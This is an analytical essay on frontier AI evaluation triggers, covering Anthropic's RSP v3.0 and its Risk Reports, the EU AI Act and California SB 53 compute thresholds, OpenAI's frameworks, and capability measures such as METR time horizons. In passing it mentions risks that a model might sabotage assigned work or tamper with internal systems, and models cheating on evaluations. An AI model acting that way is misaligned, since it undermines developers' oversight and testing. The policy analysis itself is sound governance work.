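In the post introducing version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the tests could not show whether they had crossed it. In biology, its main example, the models passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly. The company could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials. Its results were still ambiguous, especially because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

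Anthropic had described a similar difficulty two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026. It reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches once it can take over a junior researcher's whole job at the company. But it added that ruling this out with confidence required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the work it was given. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such reports for all future frontier models "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. So Anthropic was already using an undefined degree of improvement to trigger a published analysis before version 3.0 made this the general rule.

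These are good reasons to doubt that a test score can show exactly when a model becomes dangerous, but weaker reasons for dropping the 4-fold figure, which only set when Anthropic should test. If judging the results of an evaluation takes a lot of discretion, it matters more that the company can't also choose whether to run one.

The wet-lab trial provides better support for the change. A study that takes longer than the gap between models can't be finished in time for a verdict on each new model, but a regular report can include the results whenever they arrive. This is a reason to add the reports, but Anthropic could have done that and kept the compute figure.

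Anthropic based most of the rewrite on a separate argument, that if it paused alone while its competitors carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. This explains why Anthropic no longer commits to pausing on its own, but it is not relevant to how often the company should test its models.

### The case for regular reports

The best-known outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is by Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they became more positive as they studied the policy. They do not discuss the 4-fold figure, but much of what they like is in the part of the policy that replaced it.

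They welcome the reports' coverage of models that only Anthropic's staff use, since a model can be dangerous before its release. They also value the reports' explanation of why the company decided to go ahead, since no other leading developer was giving a structured one.

They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a capability threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. The same reasoning applies to the trigger. A full evaluation could delay a profitable launch, so staff had something to gain from finding that a model did not need one. An off-cycle analysis only requires them to write a document. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, sees it as an advantage that a Risk Report cannot block a release, and even the critic Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling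 Policy v3*, agrees that this makes the reports more likely to be honest and complete.

A regular report can also reveal problems that a 4-fold trigger would miss because they matter even if the models have not become more capable. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the second report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed it.

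### The case against them

Mowshowitz noticed that "the effective compute checkpoints are gone", which the change log did not mention. His main objection is that nothing in the new policy prevents Anthropic from releasing a finished model: "You can just release things." This is slightly too strong, because the Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. But the policy no longer specifies which tests must be done before a release or what result would stop it.

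He also thought that three to six months between reports was too long for a company that released a model about every two months, since Anthropic could release three models in that time. He softened this objection after realising that a significantly more capable model would need its own analysis, and that the Risk Reports came on top of the usual testing and system cards for each release. The system then made "a lot more sense" to him. His concession depends on Anthropic recognising when an improvement is significant and keeping up its usual testing, neither of which the policy guarantees.

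Williams and Freund have a related worry. Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact, so in their view it will "effectively be grading its own homework". The policy now requires an outside review in two cases: when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, and when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. (Whether outside review can make up for a trigger based on judgement is a later question.)

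The new rule is better for keeping the public informed but worse for catching a dangerous model before people use it. The old rule could in principle require tests on an unreleased model as soon as its effective compute had risen 4-fold. Under the new rule, a careful company will still run those tests, but a company in a hurry can decide that the model is only somewhat better and wait for the next report.

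### The first two reports

Anthropic released its first Risk Report with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and its second on 14 August, ten days before the six-month limit. The second report had a coverage date of 15 July, so it used the whole 30-day allowance. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like "quite a while".

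METR reviewed the sections on automated research in both reports, with access to non-public information. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the first report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the second report that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by 15 July, the report's coverage date. This review appeared 113 days later, on 5 November. The reports gave METR an argument to examine in detail, unlike a bare statement that a model represented less than a 4-fold increase, but METR's doubts came too late to affect the decisions the reports described.

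The second report also shows how hard it is to apply "significantly". By August, Anthropic had developed but not released two successors to Claude Mythos 5. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that staff used the stronger one, Model 2, heavily to write software and automate engineering. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement", though a smaller leap than an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The report covered Model 2, but if a similar model arrived just after a coverage date, someone at Anthropic would have to decide whether a noticeable improvement had significantly increased the risk, and the policy includes no measurement that could settle a disagreement.

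In November, Anthropic reached its most serious finding under the new policy without relying on any current model's results. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company stated that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. However, the policy requires outside review only for a heavily redacted report that covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold, unless the Trust requests a review. If the company has crossed the threshold but no single model has, a review may depend on the Trust asking for it.

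The rules for unreleased models soon became more important. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. While the pause lasts, such models will not trigger the clause about significantly more capable public releases. They need an off-cycle analysis only if Anthropic determines that they significantly increase the risk from misalignment or automated research. The 2024 rule would have required a full evaluation after a 4-fold rise, whether or not the company released the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described several voluntary safety measures that the company hoped "to formalize over time". Anthropic's next Risk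 Report is due by 14 February 2027.

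## Laws that kept compute numbers

Legislators were writing compute figures into law while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were removing them from their evaluation triggers. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, has one of 10^26. These thresholds determine which models and developers the law covers, whereas the companies' figures had determined when a developer must test a model again. Other rules, mostly without compute numbers, determine when a developer must repeat the tests on a covered model.

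### Which models the laws cover

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model is one "with systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The term covers models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The provider, the company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market, has extra duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

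By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider should make this estimate before the main training run begins. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, give the estimate to two significant figures, and explain the method.

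A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the class. It must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. The Commission can also add a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to the class if it finds that the model matches the most advanced ones in capability or impact.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

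California's threshold is ten times higher. At the historical growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, the compute used to train leading models grows tenfold in about 19 months. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so training in whole-number arithmetic counts too. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

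New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and drops an earlier, additional requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million.

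### The one-third test for modified models

One compute test in the EU guidelines resembles an evaluation trigger. A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. When a modification to a model with systemic risk exceeds the threshold, the new model is also classed as having systemic risk, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

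The European Commission made the test relative because the same amount of extra training data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed figure would have treated modifications of large and small models differently. The Commission expects few modifications to pass the test for now.

However, the test does not apply to the original developer. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises the position as "never a new model".

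Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If an outside company uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune it, that company becomes a provider and has to assess the modified model. If the original developer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP for further training, the one-third test does not apply, and any duty to re-test has to come from another rule.

An extra third is a 1.33-fold rise in total training compute, well below the 2-fold, 4-fold and 6-fold rises in effective compute that the companies once used. The EU therefore has a tighter compute rule for outsiders than the developers ever set for themselves, but no such rule for the developers. A reasonable explanation is that the original provider already has a continuing duty to assess its model, but the Commission thinks the provider cannot foresee how a modification on this scale by someone else would change the risk.

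### From coverage to re-testing under the EU Code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the continuing duty in detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but otherwise must show that its own methods are adequate.

A developer that has signed the EU Code of Practice and plans a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP notifies the Commission before training. It must then adopt a safety framework within four weeks, and at least two weeks before release. No later step in the process refers to the 10^25 figure.

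The framework must include "a description and justification of the trigger points" at which the developer will run lighter tests between full evaluations. The Code suggests six ways to define these points: elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, who can use the model, how much computing the model uses while it answers, and its "affordances", which include the tools it can use. Training compute is optional, so the developer could adopt a 4-fold compute trigger, test every month, or test at the end of each stage of training. But it must justify its choice, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the framework without redactions. None of the three companies' own frameworks gives a regulator that role.

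The lighter tests can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation. If the results are worrying, the company may need to widen its assessment or carry out a full one.

A company must fully evaluate a model before release, and again in two situations afterwards. The first is when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Suppose the company releases a model in June and finishes another round of post-training in September that makes the model much better at programming. It must complete a new evaluation before releasing the update, though it may reuse any parts of the June evaluation that still hold.

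This wording is close to the second condition in Google DeepMind's April 2026 rule, but the Code seems stricter on one point. It lists a material change in capabilities as an example of grounds for believing that the case has been undermined, whereas Google DeepMind treats the two as separate conditions.

The company must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, based on a full evaluation, if the model is among its most capable on the market. For the June model, the next report would be due by December. This fixed trigger for re-testing is based on time rather than compute, and it comes close to the firm deadline that Zach Stein-Perlman wanted from Anthropic in 2024. A company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The new model would need its own full evaluation.

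The third exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Samwald and colleagues set three main conditions, which a company must apply separately to each risk:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are all equal to or below those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error.
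- No known difference between the models could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

The word "all" addresses the problem raised earlier about Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1, that a model can be weaker on average but stronger in one dangerous area. The rule still has two weaknesses. First, the company may disregard "minor increases" in capability that do not materially raise the risk, and it may later use the new model as a reference for the next one if the new model has been through the full process. Small gains could then add up over several models, with no comparison to the first. Second, any model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having been through the process, provided the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

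The Code also requires a safety buffer, which it calls a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements after the tests and for tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability. The Code doesn't set the margin's size, so the company must choose one and explain it in its report.

### The trigger that California leaves to developers

A California developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. For a large developer, the report includes a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Each large developer must also explain in its published framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, since the law does not define "substantially modified". So the law uses a count of training operations to determine coverage, but re-testing depends on a judgement-based trigger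 that the developer writes.

The developer must then follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million, but a voluntary policy carries no such penalty. The law also gives developers a reason to avoid precise triggers. A company that missed a 4-fold trigger in its framework would plainly have broken the law, while one that promised to act on "significant" changes could argue about what the word means.

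Large developers must also send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their *internal* use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can substitute "another reasonable schedule". This duty matters more when companies hold models back, because they only have to publish transparency reports when they release a model.

Both sets of rules would make it harder to drop a trigger without explanation, as all three companies did with their compute figures. In California, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The EU Code requires a change log describing "how and why" the framework changed. These duties apply to the document a company uses to comply with the law, which may not be its main safety policy.

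### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI keeps its framework for legal compliance separate from its Preparedness Framework. It uses the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, to comply with the laws of California and the EU. That document covers frontier models as California defines them and models with systemic risk as the EU defines them, so the legal compute thresholds largely determine its scope, although it contains no FLOP figure. OpenAI writes there that its Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds".

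A model can therefore fall under one framework but not the other. If OpenAI used 10^24 FLOP to train a small model from scratch to find flaws in software, the model would be below both legal thresholds, but the Preparedness Framework would apply if it might reach a dangerous level in cybersecurity. The legal document also sets a far lower minimum for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

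For models subject to the EU law, OpenAI promises to complete a risk assessment and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined. Further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities is one of its examples. This follows the Code, but some of its other promises are looser:

| | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
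|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Provide an updated report on the most capable models | "Determine whether to update" the report |
| Exemption for an unchanged model | Capabilities, behaviour and affordances "have not changed" | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |
| Lighter tests | The company "will continuously" assess risk, with tests at trigger points | The company "may from time to time" run them |
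| Trigger points | Any suitable kind, with a justification | May include the release of an updated model, or reason to believe its risks have materially changed |

The second row could matter most. Under the Code, an update that improves a model slightly or gives it a new tool would end the exemption. Under OpenAI's wording, the company could find the improvement immaterial and disregard the new tool. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of the framework it maintains for the EU, so the full text may be stricter. The published version contains no compute figure for re-testing, even though compute largely determines which models it covers.

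### Why legislators keep a number that companies drop

Legislators have to classify companies they don't know, including some that haven't yet trained a large model. The European Commission chose training compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Providers can make this estimate before training ends because they have to reserve the computing in advance. If the law relied on a capability test, a company would learn too late that it needs a safety framework before releasing its model.

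The California Legislature wrote similar priorities into law. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model each year, it must consider whether developers can tell early and easily if they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify that. Outside verification is an aim, since developers still count the compute themselves.

A compute threshold is also harder to dispute. Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model depended on how OpenAI interpreted the word "frontier". California now uses a threshold of 10^26 operations instead. GPT-4.1 might have fallen below it, but OpenAI could not have reached that result by choosing its own definition. The threshold applies equally to companies whose leaders dismiss catastrophic risk.

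Developers are in a different position because they can test their own models and already know a great deal about them. Their old triggers were also harder to measure than a legal threshold, which requires a single count of operations. Developers had to infer a rise in effective compute from test results and a fitted curve.

But this difficulty comes from *effective* compute. Anthropic's complaint that how to measure it was still an open research question would not have applied to a plain count of FLOP, which the company needs anyway to comply with the law. Any of the three developers could have kept a rule to re-test after, say, every doubling of plain training compute, alongside a broader judgement about capability. Such a rule would have missed gains from better algorithms, but it would have been a clear minimum that took little effort to apply.

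### Objections to legal compute thresholds

The most serious objection to compute thresholds is that a dangerous model may fall below them. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Better algorithms make the problem worse. If they reduce the compute needed for a given performance 2.8-fold a year, the historical estimate used earlier, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 10^25 after about 27 months. California's law would not cover the new model.

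The European Commission can designate such a model, but only if it notices the model. California has no equivalent power. Its legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". They accepted this gap partly to avoid burdening small companies.

A threshold can also catch models that pose little danger. The Commission uses a separate figure of 10^23 FLOP to identify general-purpose models, and one of its examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. That model exceeds the figure but does not count as general-purpose because its range of tasks is too narrow. At the higher threshold of 10^25, a provider can contest the classification, and the Commission will consider both how far the model exceeds the threshold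 and its benchmark scores. A provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and has mediocre scores has a much better chance of succeeding than one whose model used 10^26.

Fixed numbers go out of date, too. The EU defines systemic risk partly by comparison with the most advanced models, whose capabilities keep rising, so over time the 10^25 threshold will cover more models that are well behind the frontier. The European Commission accepts in its *General FAQ* that it must adjust the figure when technology requires it, and it can do so without a new act of parliament. In California, the Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can act on them.

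New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected instead that the original RAISE bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The amended law kept the compute threshold and, like California's, added a revenue test to determine which developers have the heaviest duties. Revenue is also a crude measure and has little to do with danger, but the test spares small companies the paperwork required of large ones.

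A model can also improve after release with hardly any extra training compute, for instance through new tools or more computing time for each answer. The compute threshold that decides which models a law covers does not measure these improvements. It doesn't need to for a model that is already covered, but the duty to re-test must then come from other rules, such as the EU Code's six-month deadline and its test of material change. But for a model just below the threshold, the same improvements may create no duty to test.

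## Does training compute still show when a model needs re-testing?

OpenAI was the only one of the three companies to give a technical reason that bears on its compute figure. It said reasoning models can gain new abilities with less training than earlier methods needed. The full argument is that models now make large gains without large rises in training compute, that a compute trigger therefore misses those gains, and that a capability trigger would catch them. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others, and the newest data, from late 2026, complicate all three.

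### Gains that cost almost no training

In 2023, before the first reasoning models appeared, Davidson and colleagues surveyed post-training techniques that improve a model with little extra compute. They estimated each technique's compute-equivalent gain, the measure used earlier to size the safety buffer. For a model trained with compute C, one compares the benchmark scores with and without the technique, then estimates C′, the training compute a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′ / C.

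One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. A model without tools would therefore have needed more than 20 times Toolformer's training compute to do as well. The fine-tuning added only about 0.1% to that compute, and a trigger that counts FLOP would have recorded only that increase.

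Most of the techniques in the survey gained more than 5-fold, usually for less than 1% of the training cost, and some needed no training. Asking a model to reason step by step gained more than 9-fold on many benchmarks, but it used ten times the inference compute (the computing a model uses to answer). Using a second model to pick the best of 100 attempted solutions gained more than 26-fold on a mathematics benchmark, at 200 times the inference compute.

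These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers instead of running experiments, and had little confidence in any single one. GPT-3 and Toolformer also came from different developers, so part of the 20-fold gap may reflect how each was trained. The gain depends heavily on the test. Fine-tuning a model on examples of people following instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold on following instructions, but none on many other language benchmarks. More pretraining tends to help with nearly everything, while a calculator helps with arithmetic but does little for virology.

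### Reasoning models

Later evidence compares whole models instead of single techniques. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The scores appear to be on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. If so, o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o is slightly larger than the 20-point lead of GPT-5 (150) over Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130).

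Anthropic found much the same with its own models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took four measures of capability across the industry, fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each, and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

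Epoch could not tell which change was responsible, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and long written-out reasoning within the same few months. The three measures are also weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

The timing does point to reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The companies may have sped up when they each adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, which could explain the two dates, but nostalgebraist raises this only as a question.

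The evidence for distillation is weaker. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's detailed explanations gives about a 10-fold gain for 2.5% of the training cost. That estimate predates reasoning models, and Epoch's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. Distillation also usually brings the small model closer to the abilities of the larger one, which the developer has probably already tested.

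For 2023 to 2025, then, the first premise holds. Models improved a great deal while the quality of their pretraining hardly changed.

### What a compute trigger counts

Counting FLOP misses even some of the gains from pretraining. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of the public datasets and training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and better model design to using 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could use the same number of operations as in 2019 and get the equivalent of about 44 times as much compute, without ever setting off a trigger based on FLOP.

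The companies' triggers used effective compute, though, which includes such gains. A 44-fold rise would have set off Anthropic's 4-fold trigger twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of how fast training efficiency improves, ranging from about 2.8-fold to 4-fold a year. At those rates, a 4-fold trigger goes off every 12 to 16 months even if the developer never uses more compute. Much of the criticism of compute thresholds is about raw FLOP and does not apply to triggers based on effective compute.

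Effective compute can miss large gains in capability because of how developers measure it. Anthropic's 2024 definition referred to a pretrained model, and the usual method infers effective compute from loss. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, so this method would show almost no increase in effective compute between them. A trigger set at a 2-fold, 4-fold or 6-fold increase would have missed one of the largest recorded jumps in capability.

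But effective compute could also include gains made after training. The compute-equivalent gain uses the same unit and applies to the finished model, including its tools. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 links to the paper by Davidson and colleagues, and describes including post-training gains in one overall metric as "an ongoing area of research". A developer could have kept the figure of 4 and applied it to this broader measure. It would have had to choose which benchmarks to use, and that choice would matter more than the figure of 4, because the gains range from nothing to 3,900-fold depending on the test.

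So the second premise is true of the triggers as the companies measured them, but not of compute triggers in general. The broader version of the trigger is a capability trigger expressed in units of compute, and it has all the difficulties of measuring capability.

### Pretraining speeds up again

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that better models would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as evidence was growing in early 2025 that this approach might be "hitting a wall". Data that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026 suggest that Caputo was right about OpenAI's recent past, but that the problem was temporary.

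*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which have had only pretraining. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. At each point in a text, one takes the probability the model gave to the word or piece of a word that came next, then takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and averages the results over the text. This average is the same quantity as the loss. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

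The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of the 13 published models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the right continuation grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and 17% a year afterwards.

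If OpenAI had kept an evaluation trigger and set it at a fall of 0.05 in log-perplexity, it would have gone off about every 27 months at the earlier pace and about every four months at the pace of 2026. It would rarely have gone off while reasoning models transformed what OpenAI could offer, then would have gone off often just after OpenAI removed its real trigger. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then made a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

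The size of the break is uncertain. Techkoll reports that METR's figure ranges from about 4 to 10 depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI's sample of test text is small and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how it splits text into pieces. He adds that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, also seems to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly.

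The data also don't show how much of the improvement came from more compute. Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. gw (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, proposed in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing in a few large runs. If that is right, the steep part of the curve is partly catching up and may not last. Such a sudden series of much larger runs at a single company would also be the sort of event that compute triggers were designed for.

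Although loss fell faster, measured capability did not speed up to match. According to Techkoll, METR found no break in early 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own index. METR tentatively explains this by suggesting that models also differ in how well they use additional output when they reason at length, and that the shares of OpenAI's progress that came from lower loss and from better use of output have changed over time. An index that doesn't limit a model's output measures the combined effect.

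The first premise therefore fits 2025 better than 2026. Large gains still come from outside pretraining, but in 2026 they also came from pretraining itself. A developer using a rule designed for 2025 would have lost its warning of those pretraining gains at a bad time.

### Capability indices and saturation

A trigger based on capability needs a quick measurement, because it is used to decide whether a slow evaluation is necessary. Google DeepMind already uses general benchmarks in this way. However, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most individual benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

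Their remedy was a statistical method that puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a developer can compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's mathematics index shows how such a scale works. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a set to 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time, and a gain of one unit in ability raises this to 73%. If its ability is four units above the difficulty, it scores 98.2%, and the same gain raises the score to 99.3%. The model has improved just as much, but the change in score would be too small to notice on a test of 100 questions.

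Combining benchmarks of different difficulty delays the problem, since a harder test can take over from an easier one, but the scores are still noisy. Epoch scores Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is clearly larger than that interval, but a three-point gain could be noise. A company would still notice the total gain after several such updates if it always compared new versions with the last one it fully tested.

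A general index can also hide a gain in one dangerous ability because it is an average, a weakness already seen with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for o3. A developer could use this measure as a trigger, for example by running a full evaluation each time the horizon doubles.

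The rule would have been hard to apply to Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. That 2.4-fold rise was enough to set off the trigger, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the 5-hour figure were exact, the true rise could have been anything from almost nothing to 13-fold. The test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and the human completion times for those were often estimated rather than measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks. METR moved to a new set with much longer tasks in November 2026.

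Errors in the human times change a model's time horizon much more than they change the rate at which horizons grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. A systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Such an error affects every model in roughly the same way, so it mostly cancels when comparing two models. That favours a trigger based on how far the horizon has risen since the last evaluation over one based on a fixed level, such as 20 hours.

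However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each multiple of human time, so this mainly affects comparisons with older or much weaker models.

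METR's evaluation is also slow. It normally takes at least one to two weeks, including the time to choose suitable agent software and check whether the model cheated. METR skips some models altogether, and as of May 2026 it had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A company with its own staff could be faster, but a two-week check is a poor way to decide whether to begin a four-week round of testing.

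### Six months at the pace of 2026

Time horizons are more useful for judging whether a calendar interval is still short enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over an interval of t months the horizon then grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6):

| Interval between tests | Rise in time horizon |
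|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| 7 months | 3.8-fold |

If a model could complete ten-hour tasks half the time at one evaluation, its successor at the next evaluation, six months later, would complete 32-hour tasks at the same rate. Any safety buffer would have to cover that difference.

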